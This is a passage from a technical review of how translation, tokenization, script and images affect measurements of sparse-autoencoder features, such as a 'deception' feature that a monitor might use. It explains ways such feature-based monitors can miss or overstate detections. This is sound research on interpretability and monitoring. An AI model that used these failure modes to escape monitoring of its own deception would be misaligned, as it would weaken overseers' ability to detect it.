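Lin and colleagues also compared the translated exam with 545 questions from Chinese regional exams. The three GPT models each scored about the same on both. DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese models, scored 7.8 and 12.5 points lower on the translated exam. Unnatural Chinese might have lowered their scores, but they may also have learned more of the material that Chinese exams cover. A third Chinese model did slightly better on the translated exam.

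Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison on a larger scale in *Gold vs. Translation*. They tested 29 models on translated versions of MMLU and on six benchmarks written locally in Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Estonian and Lithuanian. One benchmark had separate Estonian and Lithuanian parts, so there were seven pairings of a local test with a translated one. For each pairing, they measured how similarly the two tests ranked the models, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

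Agreement was highest for Swedish entrance and professional exams (0.89) and lowest for questions about Swedish people and events (0.51). Ignoring ties, both tests would rank two randomly chosen models in the same order about 94% of the time for the exams and 76% for the questions about people and events.

Strong models do well on almost any test, so some agreement between translated and local scores is guaranteed. The researchers therefore checked whether the translated score helped predict the local one after controlling for a model's size and its score on a reading test in the same language. It helped clearly in four pairings, weakly in two, and not significantly for the Swedish facts. But the Swedish facts were the only questions without multiple-choice answers, so the format may explain part of the difference.

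A translated test covers only the situations in its source text. A "deception" test translated from American news, for example, covers the kinds of deception American journalists write about. Even if the translation is excellent, good results on it are weak evidence that the feature would detect deception in a Serbian village feud.

Testing on texts from different countries creates the opposite difficulty, because the content changes along with the language. *Human Values in a Single Sentence* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) trained classifiers to detect 19 values, such as humility and tradition, in about 74,000 English sentences from news articles and political manifestos. Only 13.9% were originally written in English, and the rest were machine-translated from eight other languages, including Turkish, Dutch and Hebrew.

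A researcher could divide this corpus and ask whether a classifier does better on the translations or on the originals. But the translated sentences come from different articles, about different subjects, and some values may be more common in them. Better results on the translations would therefore not be enough to show that simplified vocabulary makes values easier to detect.

A classifier can score differently on translations and originals just because a concept is more common in one than in the other. The usual measure, F1, combines precision and recall, and precision falls when a concept is rarer. Suppose a classifier detects 70% of the sentences that express a value and wrongly flags 5% of the others, whether or not the sentence is a translation. If the value appears in 10% of the translations and 5% of the originals, the classifier's F1 is 0.65 on the translations and 0.53 on the originals.

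### Translations have dialects

The source language also affects the translated text. Kunz trained small language models on English text that Gemma-3-27B had translated from 24 languages, with one model per source language. In 100-megabyte samples, native English contained about 836,000 distinct words, while the translated samples contained between 351,000 and 611,000.

A model trained on translations from one language was somewhat better at predicting translations from another if the two source languages had similar grammar. Kunz describes the results as "dialects" of translationese. The correlation between grammatical similarity and prediction error was only about −0.25, so similarity accounted for about 6% of the variation in error. Subject matter also affected the results. The text from Telugu contained nearly twice as many names of people as native English text, and most of the other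 models predicted it poorly.

The same thing could affect a test with several target languages. If the Russian and Serbian sentences are both translated from English, both may carry traces of English, which could raise their overlap with each other as well as with English. Kunz studied translation into English, where machine translation is strongest, so the traces in Serbian may be heavier.

Kunz points out that much of the web text in smaller languages is machine-translated, so a model may have learned much of its Serbian from translations. Machine-translated test sentences would then resemble its training text more closely than sentences by native writers would, which could make a feature look more reliable in Serbian than it is.

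### Where feature studies get their text

Each of these experiments measured task scores, how well a model predicts text, or how easily a classifier recognises a translation. None recorded which features fired. They give good reason to suspect that translation affects measurements of features, but the 6 to 8 points of lost accuracy cannot be converted into a miss rate.

The easiest way to get test text for a feature study is to machine-translate English prompts and use them without a human check. In *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering*, Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead used 1,000 sentence pairs per language from Tatoeba, a public collection of example sentences and their translations. They looked for the features whose average activation differed most between the English sentences and their Chinese, Japanese, Spanish or French counterparts.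 Changing one such feature made Gemma models switch from English to the target language in up to 90% of cases.

This is strong evidence that those features help control the output language. But Chou and colleagues judged success with an automatic language identifier, which would presumably count stilted French as French. The result therefore does not show whether a feature represents French in general or partly represents the French found in translated sentences.

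The Wikipedia sentences in Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge check are probably better in this respect, because editors often write each language's article separately. But Valentini and colleagues warn that smaller editions of Wikipedia may include articles translated from English.

The sentences in Karne's study of Serbian were professional translations, but the paraphrases varied more in quality. Native speakers accepted 96.0% of the paraphrases in English, 90.7% in Russian and 70.7% in Serbian.

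Keeping the unaccepted paraphrases in a test could by itself create a gap between languages. Suppose a feature misses 20% of good paraphrases and 45% of poor ones in every language. Its miss rate would be 21% in English and 27% in Serbian, only because a larger share of the Serbian paraphrases are poor. This problem affects measurements on the paraphrases much more than those on the professionally translated sentences. It does not affect Karne's comparison between alphabets, because both versions contain the same awkward phrases.

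Native speakers may also miss translationese. When Valentini and colleagues had Google's Gemini write directly in German, their classifier marked 60.2% of the samples as translated. A native speaker who read a small set of individual sentences from the same source marked none. These results don't contradict each other, because the classifier had far more text in each sample. But they suggest that people notice odd phrases more readily than unusual frequencies of ordinary words.

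### Native text and round trips

Two controls can help separate the feature's behaviour from the translator's. A native-text control tests the feature on text originally written in Serbian. A round-trip control translates the English texts into Serbian and back, then tests the feature on the resulting English.

People should write the native texts, because a language model's output can resemble a translation even when nobody asked it to translate, as Gemini's German does. To keep English wording out of their prompts, Valentini and colleagues had German and Spanish speakers memorise the task and then describe it in their own words. The same method would work for short deception scenarios.

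Suppose a "deception" feature gives these invented results:

| Test text | Share on which the feature fires |
|---|---|
| Original English | 90% |
| English after a round trip through Serbian | 84% |
| Serbian translated from English | 45% |
| Native Serbian | 30% |

Translating the English texts into Serbian lowers the feature's detection rate by 45 percentage points, while translating them into Serbian and back lowers it by 6. The original and round-tripped texts are both in English, so the 6-point drop cannot come from how the feature handles different languages. If the Serbian translations had lost the deception in a large share of texts, the feature should have missed far more of the round-tripped ones. Lost meaning is therefore unlikely to explain most of the Serbian misses.

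But a round trip can also hide a bad translation. A machine translating "navukao vunu preko očiju" back into English will probably produce "pulled the wool over their eyes", which looks perfect even though the Serbian would have puzzled a native reader. The control doesn't test whether the Serbian was natural, and a feature might fail to activate on it because it wasn't.

Filtering out poor translations can also hide the damage translation does. Lin and colleagues discarded back-translations whose wording differed too much from the original, which removed 15 of their 228 exam questions and 13 of 100 questions from a reading test. This is sensible when a researcher wants clean pairs, but a feature study meant to measure the damage should report results both with and without the discarded texts.

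The native-text control tests whether the feature fires only because of leftover English names and idioms, a question the round trip leaves open. Such a feature would do badly on native Serbian, so good results there would rule out that explanation. The 30% in the table suggests that the translated test overstated how well the feature works, but it could also mean that the native texts describe subtler deception.

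Translating those native texts into English would help to decide between the two. If the feature fires on 88% of the English versions, the problem is probably that it works poorly on Serbian, not that the deception is too subtle. If it fires on only 35%, the texts are hard in either language, or the translation lost something. Even the 88% result calls for some caution, because translators tend to make things more explicit and may well render "he smeared their eyes" as "he deceived them".

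## How do tokenization and script change the result?

A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, may turn an English passage into 30 tokens and even a perfect translation of it into 60 or 90. A feature has one activation per token, so the longer version gives it more chances to fire and more tokens to average over. The last token may also be a whole word in one language and part of a word in another.

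### One sentence, three token counts

Token fertility is the average number of tokens a tokenizer produces per word. The table shows an invented sentence in three languages, with dots where a tokenizer might split the words.

| Language | Sentence | Words | Tokens | Tokens per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | The auditor dece·ived the bank | 5 | 6 | 1.2 |
| Serbian | Rev·izor je pre·var·io ban·ku | 4 | 8 | 2.0 |
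| Greek | Ο ε·λεγ·κ·τής εξ·απ·ά·τη·σε την τρ·ά·πε·ζα | 5 | 15 | 3.0 |

The token splits are also invented, but the ratios are realistic. In *The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages*, Ovcharov (2026) ran the same sentences in 25 languages through six tokenizers. English averaged 1.23 tokens per word, Spanish 1.46, Croatian 2.31 and Greek 3.09.

Tokenizers build their vocabulary from character sequences that are common in their training text. A common English word gets its own token, while a word that was rare in that text is split into several. Languages with many word endings also tend to need more tokens.

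Tokenization can depend as much on the model as on the language. Greek took 2.29 tokens per word with Llama 4 Maverick's tokenizer and 5.73 with Qwen3's. Gemma 2 split the Ukrainian word for "responsibility" into four recognisable parts, while Qwen3 split it into nine tokens, several of them single letters. If a feature study finds no tokenization problems in a Gemma model, that result may therefore not hold for Qwen.

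The spread is much wider outside Europe. Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, measured African languages with GPT-5's tokenizer and found a median fertility 1.88 times that of English. The highest figure, 8.92 times, was for Bambara in the N'Ko script. Of the tokenizers compared, Gemma 4's did best on these languages but still averaged 2.38 times its English figure.

Languages differ in how much they pack into a word, so tokens per word (fertility) is an imperfect measure of how many chances a feature has to fire. The Finnish word "taloissammekin" means "in our houses too". If a tokenizer splits each version into four tokens, fertility is four in Finnish and one in English, but a feature has four chances to fire in both. Somide also reports characters per token and bytes per token, partly because word counts are unreliable for languages that build long words.

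In the study of Serbian, Karne reports that the Gemma-3-27B tokenizer produced an average of 26 tokens per sentence for English, 36 for Russian, 40 for Serbian in Latin script and 45 for Serbian in Cyrillic. The Cyrillic Serbian sentences took 71% more tokens than the English ones. Fertility alone (2.26 tokens per word for Cyrillic Serbian and 1.24 for English) would give 82% more, but the Serbian sentences have slightly fewer words.

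### Longer texts have more accidents

Under maximum pooling, a text counts as a hit if the feature fires on any of its tokens. This makes the result depend on length. If a feature fires by accident on a share $p$ of tokens, and the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one in a text of $n$ tokens is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With an accident rate of 0.2%, a feature fires somewhere in 5.8% of 30-token texts and in 16.5% of 90-token texts.

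A hypothetical "deception" feature correctly detects 90 of 100 deceptive texts in each of two languages. Each language also has 900 innocent texts, and every text has 30 tokens in English and 90 in translation. The extra tokens give the feature more chances to fire by accident, so it fires on about 52 of the innocent English texts and about 148 of the translated ones. As a result, 63% of the English texts on which it fires are deceptive, compared with 38% of the translated ones, even though it detects deceptive texts equally well in both languages.

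Accidental firings also make the miss rate look lower than it is. A feature that did not respond to deception would still fire on 16.5% of the deceptive 90-token texts. Researchers can correct for this by measuring how often the feature fires on unrelated texts with the same number of tokens. If it fires on 50% of the deceptive texts and 16.5% of the unrelated ones, its real detection rate is about 1 − 0.5/0.835 = 40%.

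The formula somewhat overestimates the problem when accidental firings cluster. For example, five accidental firings on the five fragments of one surname affect only one text.

Cutting every text to the same number of tokens gives a feature equal chances to fire by accident, but the texts then differ in how much content they contain. Harrasse and colleagues counted a feature as active in a sequence if it fired on at least one of 16 tokens. At the tokens-per-word rates Karne measured, 16 tokens hold about 13 words of English but only 7 of Cyrillic Serbian. If a concept comes up once in 200 words in both languages and a feature always fires on it, the feature will be active in 6.3% of the English sequences and 3.5% of the Serbian ones.

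This error is small. The feature would score 0.94 on an entropy scale where 1 means that a feature belongs equally to both languages. The error should be even smaller in Harrasse and colleagues' own experiment, because they trained the tokenizer on equal amounts of text in each of their five languages. However, the tokenizer still often broke Arabic words into small fragments.

Firing rates per token have the same weakness. Dividing by the number of tokens corrects for having more English text, but not for English using fewer tokens to say the same thing. A feature that fires once per mention of a concept will have a rate 45% lower in Cyrillic Serbian than in English, because the Serbian text uses more tokens per word.

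Two sets of features can also look alike by chance. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used intersection over union, also called Jaccard overlap, to measure how similarly Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the same text in different languages. Such a score needs a rule for which features count as active in a passage. If a feature counts when it fires just once, long passages will share features by chance.

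The same formula gives the size of this effect. If every feature in a dictionary has probability $q$ of being active in a text by accident, the expected overlap between two unrelated texts is about $q/(2-q)$. At an accident rate of 0.2% per token, the expected overlap is 3% for texts of 30 tokens, 9% for 90 tokens and 29% for 300.

In *Features & In-context learning*, Jermyn and Gurnee listed spurious activations as one possible reason why the measured overlap between translations rises with length. They are unlikely to be the whole reason, because they would also have raised the overlap between unrelated paragraphs, which fell.

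### Averages shrink brief signals

Mean pooling averages a feature's activation over all the tokens in a text. If the feature activates at 6 on one token and 0 on the rest, the mean is 0.6 when the text has 10 tokens and 0.2 when it has 30. A researcher who counts any mean above 0.5 as a detection would find the concept in the 10-token version and miss it in the 30-token version.

Mean pooling does not dilute a feature that fires equally on every token, since an activation of 6 on each of thirty tokens still averages 6. It therefore favours features for properties that run through a whole text, such as its language, over features for something mentioned once. In a high-fertility language, this can make a model seem to represent a text's language but not its topic.

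*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives an example from a different tool, which describes a model's activity in ordinary sentences. The paper averaged the activity over windows of various widths before describing it. In one test, the tool had to reveal a secret word, which the descriptions mentioned mostly at the start of the model's reply, and wider windows made it steadily worse. In another test, it had to expose fabricated passages, and wider windows helped until they were longer than the fabrications.

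The best window size may therefore differ between languages. A 20-word fabrication takes up about 25 tokens in English and 45 in Cyrillic Serbian, so a window tuned on English would cover only about half of the Serbian one at a time.

### The last token is sometimes in the wrong place

Last-token pooling uses only the final token, so quirks elsewhere in the text cannot affect it. But the final token of the invented sentence is a whole word in English ("bank") and a word fragment in Serbian ("ku") and Greek ("ζα").

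Splitting a word into fragments matters less than it might seem, because the model has already processed the rest of the word when it reaches the last fragment. In Harrasse and colleagues' 12-layer models, the early layers, up to layer 3, combine the fragments of Arabic words. Karne's label tests began at layer 16 of a 62-layer model, by which point most of this recombination is probably complete. The complete sentences that Karne prints also end in a full stop or a closing quotation mark, so the final token was probably the same in both Serbian alphabets.

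Word order is harder to correct for. Japanese normally puts the verb at the end, so a feature that fires on "deceived" could fire on the last word of the Japanese sentence. In "The auditor deceived the bank", two words follow the verb. If the feature fires only on the verb, last-token pooling will record a hit in Japanese and a miss in English, although the feature fired in both sentences.

### Studies disagree about which rule to use

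Karne compared last-token, maximum and mean pooling on Gemma-3-27B. Only last-token pooling cleanly separated related texts from unrelated ones. The overlap was close to 1 under maximum pooling and fluctuated from layer to layer under mean pooling.

*Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion with descriptions of colours. Mean and maximum pooling gave similar results, while last-token pooling could be "unstable and model-dependent". *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) measured how well a language model's representations match those of an image model, and found that averaging over the generated tokens gave a better match than taking the maximum or any single token.

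Both studies used the model's whole activity without breaking it down into sparse features. That difference probably explains much of the disagreement, because with an autoencoder it matters whether researchers encode each token and then pool the activations, or pool the model's activity and then encode the result.

Karne presumably pooled across tokens before encoding, because mean and maximum pooling gave very different results. Feature activations are never negative, so their mean over a text is above zero exactly when their maximum is. If Karne had encoded each token first and counted every feature with a pooled value above zero, both methods would have given the same set of features.

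Pooling token activations before encoding them can hide a feature. Suppose the feature's encoder returns 6 on one token and 0 on nine others, and the autoencoder sets anything below 2 to zero. Encoding each token and then averaging gives 0.6, so the feature counts as active. If the activations are averaged first, the encoder returns 0.6, which the autoencoder sets to zero, so the feature counts as silent.

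Taking the maximum first is even odder because it picks the largest value separately for each of the thousands of numbers in the model's activity, so the resulting list may not resemble the activity on any real token. If a few very large values appear in every text, perhaps on the marker that opens it, they could make all the lists look alike, which would explain an overlap close to 1.

Karne's comparison is a good reason not to feed pooled activity to an autoencoder trained on single tokens. It provides much less evidence about encoding each token first and pooling afterwards, as a monitor does when it flags any text in which a feature fires.

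It is also somewhat circular to choose the rule that best separates related texts from unrelated ones and then report how well they separate. Karne had little choice, since a measure that scores everything near 1 is useless. It helps that the effects of script, wording, language and meaning came in the same order under mean pooling, though their sizes differed.

### The assistant direction in 31 languages

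It is hard to tell from invented examples how much fertility distorts a real comparison. The best check among these studies comes from *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026), which compares a single direction across 31 languages in Qwen3-32B. The direction separates the model's usual behaviour as an assistant from its behaviour when it plays a character, such as an alien or a soldier.

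Yoo and colleagues extracted the direction separately in each language. The model answered translated questions first as itself and then in 30 roles, and another model picked out the answers that were fully in character. The researchers averaged the first model's activity over the tokens of each answer, then subtracted the role-playing average from the ordinary one to get the direction. The length of this difference shows how far apart the two kinds of behaviour are.

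The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. By this measure, similarity to English ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. Random variation explains little of this difference. Two separate extractions agreed at 0.969 in English and 0.886 in Swahili, and correcting for this noise would raise Swahili's similarity to English only to about 0.41.

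Languages with a larger share of web pages had directions that were longer and more similar to the English one. But languages that are rarer on the web also tend to have higher fertility (more tokens per word), and the method averages over tokens, so the tokenizer could have caused the pattern.

Yoo and colleagues tested this by measuring fertility on their questions in tokens per character, because Chinese, Japanese, Thai and Burmese do not separate words with spaces. They then put fertility and web share into one regression to estimate the association of each while holding the other constant.

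| | Similarity to English | Length of direction |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with web share | 0.774 | 0.904 |
| Correlation with fertility | −0.875 | −0.755 |
| Coefficient of web share, fertility held constant | 0.485 (p = 0.002) | 0.758 (p < 0.001) |
| Coefficient of fertility, web share held constant | −0.429 (p = 0.005) | Not significant (p = 0.544) |

On its own, fertility predicts similarity to English slightly better than web share does. With both in the regression, each still predicts similarity, but only web share clearly predicts length. Yoo and colleagues reasonably conclude that fertility does not fully explain the link with web share, but anyone comparing directions between languages should still consider fertility.

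The result is odd in one respect, because simple dilution should produce the opposite pattern. Suppose the assistant signal is present on every English token but on only half of the Swahili tokens, and the rest are uninformative fragments. Averaging would make the Swahili direction half as long without changing where it points, so fertility would predict length but have no effect on similarity.

Something other than dilution must therefore be involved. The fragments may add their own activity, such as activity from combining them into words, and this could rotate the direction. Or fertility may be a proxy for something the regression left out, such as the amount of each language in Qwen's training data, which web share only roughly approximates. Chinese shows how rough this approximation can be. It is one of the most common languages on the web, and Qwen's developer is Chinese, yet the Chinese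 direction had a similarity of only 0.621 to the English one and was the longest of the 31.

The regression also covers only 30 languages, and its two predictors rise and fall together, so a p-value of 0.544 does not show that fertility has no effect on length. If rarity on the web causes a language to be split into more tokens, and the splitting changes the direction, then holding fertility constant removes part of the real effect of rarity.

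Averaging may also have affected the size of the averaged activity, which varied by language from 123 in Greek to 184 in Chinese. Qwen3's tokenizer split Greek more heavily than any other language in Ovcharov's European comparison. Averages shrink when token vectors point in different directions (the average of (1, 0) and (0, 1) has a length of only 0.71), so the extra fragments might explain Greek's low value, though one language is weak evidence.

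In a separate check on the assistant's ordinary state, Yoo and colleagues cut every answer to its first 96 tokens, and the link with web share remained. This rules out the objection that the link arose because some languages had longer answers, but it does not equalise content. At the rates Ovcharov measured, 96 tokens hold about 78 words of English and, with Qwen3's tokenizer, 17 words of Greek.

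Fertility can also complicate studies that use similarity to English as a predictor. In *DEPART*, Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026) tried to explain why seven language models score better in some languages than in others. They compared how each model arranges the same sentences in English and in another language, averaging its activity over tokens. Each standard deviation increase in similarity went with scores 6.5 percentage points higher on tests of understanding and 9.4 points higher on tests of reasoning. Since fertility might affect both the similarity and the scores, they included it as a separate predictor.

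### Does a new alphabet mean new features?

Two studies of script seem to contradict each other. Verma and colleagues automatically converted sentences from non-Latin scripts into Latin letters and found that the two versions shared almost no units (neurons or autoencoder features). Karne converted Serbian from Cyrillic to Latin and found that most features stayed the same.

Verma and colleagues found that the sets of units for native and romanized text typically had an overlap below 0.3, and that the romanized set had almost no overlap with the English one either. For Hindi, just removing the accents from the romanized text produced a largely different set. Larger models handled romanized text better but still had separate sets of units for it.

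Karne found an average overlap of 0.73 between the two Serbian scripts. The table lists this with the study's other comparisons. Its last column shows how many features two texts would share if each activated 22 features, about the average at one middle layer.

| Texts compared | What differs | Jaccard overlap | Shared features out of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serbian Latin and Serbian Cyrillic | Script | 0.73 | 19 |
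| English and English paraphrase | Wording | 0.63 | 17 |
| Serbian and Russian, both Cyrillic | Language | 0.50 | 15 |
| English and Russian paraphrase | Script, language and wording | 0.39 | 12 |
| English and unrelated Russian | All of these, and meaning | 0.13 | 5 |

Changing the alphabet therefore altered fewer features than rewording a sentence in English did. Texts that share only their meaning had an overlap of 0.39, compared with 0.13 for unrelated texts, which is good evidence that some features respond to content across languages and scripts. The overlap for texts that share only their meaning reached 0.57 in the lower-middle layers.

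The exact values depend on the model and its autoencoders. In Llama-3.1-8B, the overlap between the Serbian scripts averaged only 0.48, though it was still the highest of the four main comparisons.

The two studies disagree mainly because they counted different things. Verma and colleagues used LAPE to select units that fire mainly in one language, then compared the selected sets. Karne compared every feature active on a sentence's last token. For example, a Hindi text in its own script might activate 100 features, of which 90 respond to its content and grammar and 10 mark it as Hindi in that script. In Latin letters, it might activate the same 90 and a different 10. The overlap would be 90/110 = 0.82 for all features and zero for the ones that mark the language.

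Keeping such markers separate helps a model continue a text in the right alphabet, whatever the text is about. In Karne's study, too, the overlap between the Serbian scripts dropped sharply near the output, where the model selects its next token.

Another experiment by Verma and colleagues fits this explanation. They shuffled the words within each sentence and selected the units again. For languages with distinctive scripts, such as Thai and Korean, the old and new sets often overlapped by more than 0.7. Units that are still selected after shuffling but not after romanization probably respond to the characters and words themselves, so they are poor evidence about whether a feature for deception would persist when the script changes.

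Romanized text is also less familiar to the model than either Serbian script. Serbs write in both alphabets, while romanized text is, according to Karne, largely synthetic and rarely seen by models. People often type Hindi in Latin letters online, so Karne's claim is too strong for Hindi, but they seldom use the accents that an automatic converter adds. Verma and colleagues' result may therefore partly reflect unusual spelling rather than script.

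Differences in how much the tokenizer splits the text could also contribute to the separation. Verma and colleagues argue that tokenization is not a sufficient explanation, because the separation lasts well beyond the first layers. But a marker for romanized Hindi would be useful in later layers however the model recognised the text, so the persistence of the separation doesn't show what caused it.

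Karne tested tokenization more directly. The Cyrillic version of a sentence had on average 5.4 more tokens than the Latin one. Sentences with a larger difference had slightly less overlap (correlation −0.172), so differences in token count accounted for about 3% of the variation in overlap. The difference in token count had no detectable relationship with the number of active features.

This is reassuring for Serbian, but the test compares sentences with larger and smaller differences, so it would not detect a loss of overlap that was the same in every sentence. Cyrillic also adds only 14% more tokens, so we can infer little about a script like N'Ko, which can take several times as many tokens as English. Karne ran the check on overlaps averaged over all layers, not on the miss rates of labelled features, so it can't rule out tokenization as a cause of the higher Cyrillic miss rate in deep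 layers.

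## What does it show when a feature found in text fires on an image?

Templeton and colleagues scored the specificity of their Golden Gate Bridge feature only on text, so the scores don't measure how often the bridge appears in photographs that activate the feature.

Moving from text to images is a bigger step than moving from English to Serbian, because the training data of an autoencoder trained only on web text contains no images but probably includes at least a little Serbian.

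### How a picture becomes tokens

*LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to turn a language model into a vision-language model, which accepts pictures as well as text. A vision encoder, a separate network trained on images, cuts the picture into small squares called patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A projector, often a very small network, converts each list into the format the language model uses for its tokens. The converted patches, called image tokens, join the text tokens in a single sequence, and the language model's layers process both kinds in the same way.

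The models that Kravets, Li and colleagues built in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) divide each 224-by-224-pixel picture into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. That gives 16 rows of 16 patches, or 256 image tokens.

An image token can carry information about other parts of the picture, because the vision encoder mixes information between patches. Kravets and colleagues took the image token on which a feature fired most strongly and checked whether it lay inside the box around the object named by the feature's label. The token was inside the box 93% of the time with DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions, but only 20% of the time with CLIP, an encoder trained to match pictures with captions. If the boxes covered a fifth of the average picture, a randomly chosen token would match CLIP's result. A "cat" feature can therefore fire on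 a patch of bare wall because a cat is elsewhere in the room, so it is safer to count the pictures a feature fires on than the patches.

### An autoencoder outside its training range

Training on text sets an autoencoder's weights and firing thresholds to suit text. The toy feature in the first section, with encoder weights (0.8, 0.6) and offset −0.5, shows what can go wrong on images. If every image token has an extra (1.0, 0.5) in its activity because it comes from an image, a patch of blank sky with no other activity gives 0.8 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.6, so the feature fires on every picture.

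A shift in the opposite direction would move the strong token from (2.0, 1.5) to (1.0, 1.0) and lower its activation from 2.0 to 0.9. An autoencoder that sets activations below 1 to zero would then miss the concept.

Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, measured how well a text-trained autoencoder works on image tokens. They connected CLIP to Gemma 2 2B and trained only the projector between them, leaving the language model unchanged. Using 5,000 examples, they compared image tokens with text that gave the same information. In early layers, the autoencoder reconstructed image tokens poorly and activated too many features on them. The gap with text closed at around layer 18 of 26.

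In the later layers, the features' labels also began to match the pictures. For each of 1,000 pictures, Venhoff and colleagues took the three strongest features and asked GPT-4o whether any of their labels strongly matched something in the picture. This test is fairly generous. If an unrelated label had a 10% chance of seeming to match, about 27% of pictures would pass by accident (1 − 0.9³).

Before this test, the researchers discarded features that fired on more than 5% of the pictures or 0.5% of the text corpus. This filter removes a lot of noise, but it also means a feature that fires on half of all pictures never counts as a failure. It could also discard good features, such as a perfect "person" feature if people appear in 30% of the pictures.

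Kravets and colleagues found the same late convergence in two sizes of Gemma 2, but not in Llama 3.1 8B, where the text autoencoder reconstructed image tokens badly at every layer. They then trained the projector with an extra penalty for image activity that the autoencoder could not reconstruct. With the penalty, the autoencoder reconstructed image tokens well from the first layer, and the rate of matching labels roughly tripled with DINOv2 and Gemma 2 2B. This is a promising way to make models easier to interpret, but it doesn't make text labels any more reliable in models trained without the penalty.

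Training the autoencoder on images improves reconstruction, although images may remain harder to reconstruct than text. *SAE-V* (2025) reports that autoencoders trained on multimodal data reconstructed activity better than text-trained ones in every model it compared. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) adapted a language model's dictionary to a multimodal model. The versions adapted on image tokens levelled off with more unexplained variance than the version adapted on text tokens.

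Image tokens can have meaning that words could describe even when their reconstruction is poor. Krojer and colleagues compared image tokens with a language model's activity on words in about three million captions. GPT-5 judged that an average of 68% of image tokens across 15 models matched at least one of their five nearest words. Two older methods, which compare tokens with the model's vocabulary instead of with words in context, gave 32% and 24%.

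Krojer and colleagues also found that image tokens in the earliest layers most resembled text from the middle layers, such as layers 8 to 16. This may partly explain the poor reconstruction at early layers. An autoencoder trained on text at layer 2 could fail on image tokens from the same layer because they resemble text at layer 10.

Anyone who applies a text-trained autoencoder to images should report the share of variance it leaves unexplained on image tokens, next to the share for text at the same layer. Raw squared error can mislead because the total variance may differ between the two. An error of 30 is 30% of a variance of 100 but 10% of a variance of 300. If the features explain 20% of the variance on images, a concept's absence from the list of active features is very weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

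### Accidental firing on 256 tokens

If a feature fires by accident on 0.2% of tokens, the formula from the previous section gives it a 40% chance of firing at least once on a 256-token image (1 − 0.998²⁵⁶) and an 87% chance on a 1,024-token image.

Clustering lowers these figures, as it does for text, and is likely in images because neighbouring patches often look alike. If accidental firings always came in groups of eight adjacent patches, only about 6% of 256-token pictures would contain any. But a rate of accidental firings measured on text may be far too low for images, because nobody has fitted the thresholds to them, so researchers need to measure the rate again on unrelated pictures.

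Accidental firing is a much bigger problem for someone who searches the whole dictionary. If each of its 16,384 features had a 40% chance of firing somewhere in a picture by accident, about 6,550 would fire. If one feature in 1,000 had a label related to deception, six or seven features with such labels would fire on a photograph unrelated to deception.

### What else could make the feature fire?

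A feature that fires far more often than chance on pictures of deception may still be responding to something else the pictures have in common.

| Other explanation | Example for a "deception" feature | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the picture | A screenshot that contains "scam" | Blur the words, then print the same words on a neutral picture |
| A caption or prompt | The prompt asks whether the man is lying | Use one neutral prompt throughout, and also run it with a blank image |
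| Background or colour | Dark alleys and hooded figures | Show honest acts in alleys and deceptive acts in daylight |
| A broader concept | Threat, crime or secrecy | Show a charging bear (threat without deception) and a card trick (deception without threat) |

The first explanation dates back to at least 2021, when researchers at OpenAI described single neurons in CLIP that responded to the same subject in several forms. One fired on photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and the written word "spider". They also showed that CLIP could mistake an apple for an iPod if someone stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on it. CLIP was trained on pictures paired with captions, so it is less surprising for its neurons to link the two than for a feature found using only text to fire on pictures. But many vision-language models use CLIP as their image encoder, so whatever it picks up from written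 words in an image can reach the language model.

Recent models still react strongly to writing in pictures. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested when ten vision-language models refuse harmful requests. For 472 such requests, they combined three kinds of prompt with eight image conditions: no image, a blank, random noise, a safe photograph, a harmful image, and the request itself written out in three styles.

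One neutral prompt asked for the steps of the activity in the picture. With that prompt, the models refused 65% of the time on average when the picture showed something harmful and 88% of the time when it contained written text. All ten models refused more often with the text. A written request usually states the harm more exactly than a scene can, so the models' ability to read doesn't explain the whole gap. The experiment also measured refusals, not which features fired. Still, a gap this large is a good reason to check every test picture for words.

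A prompt's effect on image tokens depends on its position, because a token usually takes in information only from earlier tokens. Venhoff and colleagues put the image tokens directly after the start marker, so the question that followed could not affect them, and they left the question's tokens out of the label test. If the prompt comes first, or if the model lets image tokens take in later text, a question about lying can activate the "deception" feature on the image tokens, whatever the picture shows.

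It is harder to rule out with a single comparison image that a feature responds to the background or to a broader concept. Templeton and colleagues used a picture of Taylor Swift as a comparison for the Golden Gate Bridge feature. That could rule out a feature that fires on nearly everything, but not one for red towers, foggy bays or suspension bridges in general. Pictures of other suspension bridges would have been a harder test, especially because the feature responds weakly to similar bridges in text.

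### Chosen pictures and matched pictures

Suppose a "deception" feature fires on all five deceptive pictures tested and on none of five landscapes. Even if both sets were random samples, the feature could plausibly fire on as few as 55% of deceptive pictures in general, since 0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05. By the same calculation, it could fire on as many as 45% of landscapes.

If the researcher chose the five deceptive pictures because the feature fired on them, they are not evidence of sensitivity. If the feature fires by chance on 40% of unrelated pictures, a folder of 100 would contain about 40 that the researcher could choose.

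A larger sample helps only if the negative pictures are difficult enough. Matched negatives resemble the positive pictures in everything except the concept. For example, one picture might show a card player slipping an ace into his sleeve, and its match might show the same player laying down the ace. The table gives invented results for 100 pictures of each kind.

| Pictures | Feature fires | Feature silent |
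|---|---|---|
| Deceptive scenes | 60 | 40 |
| Landscapes | 5 | 95 |
| Matched honest scenes | 50 | 50 |

With landscapes as the negatives, specificity is 60/65, or 92%. With matched scenes it drops to 60/110, or 55%, so most of the apparent response to deception was a response to people playing cards.

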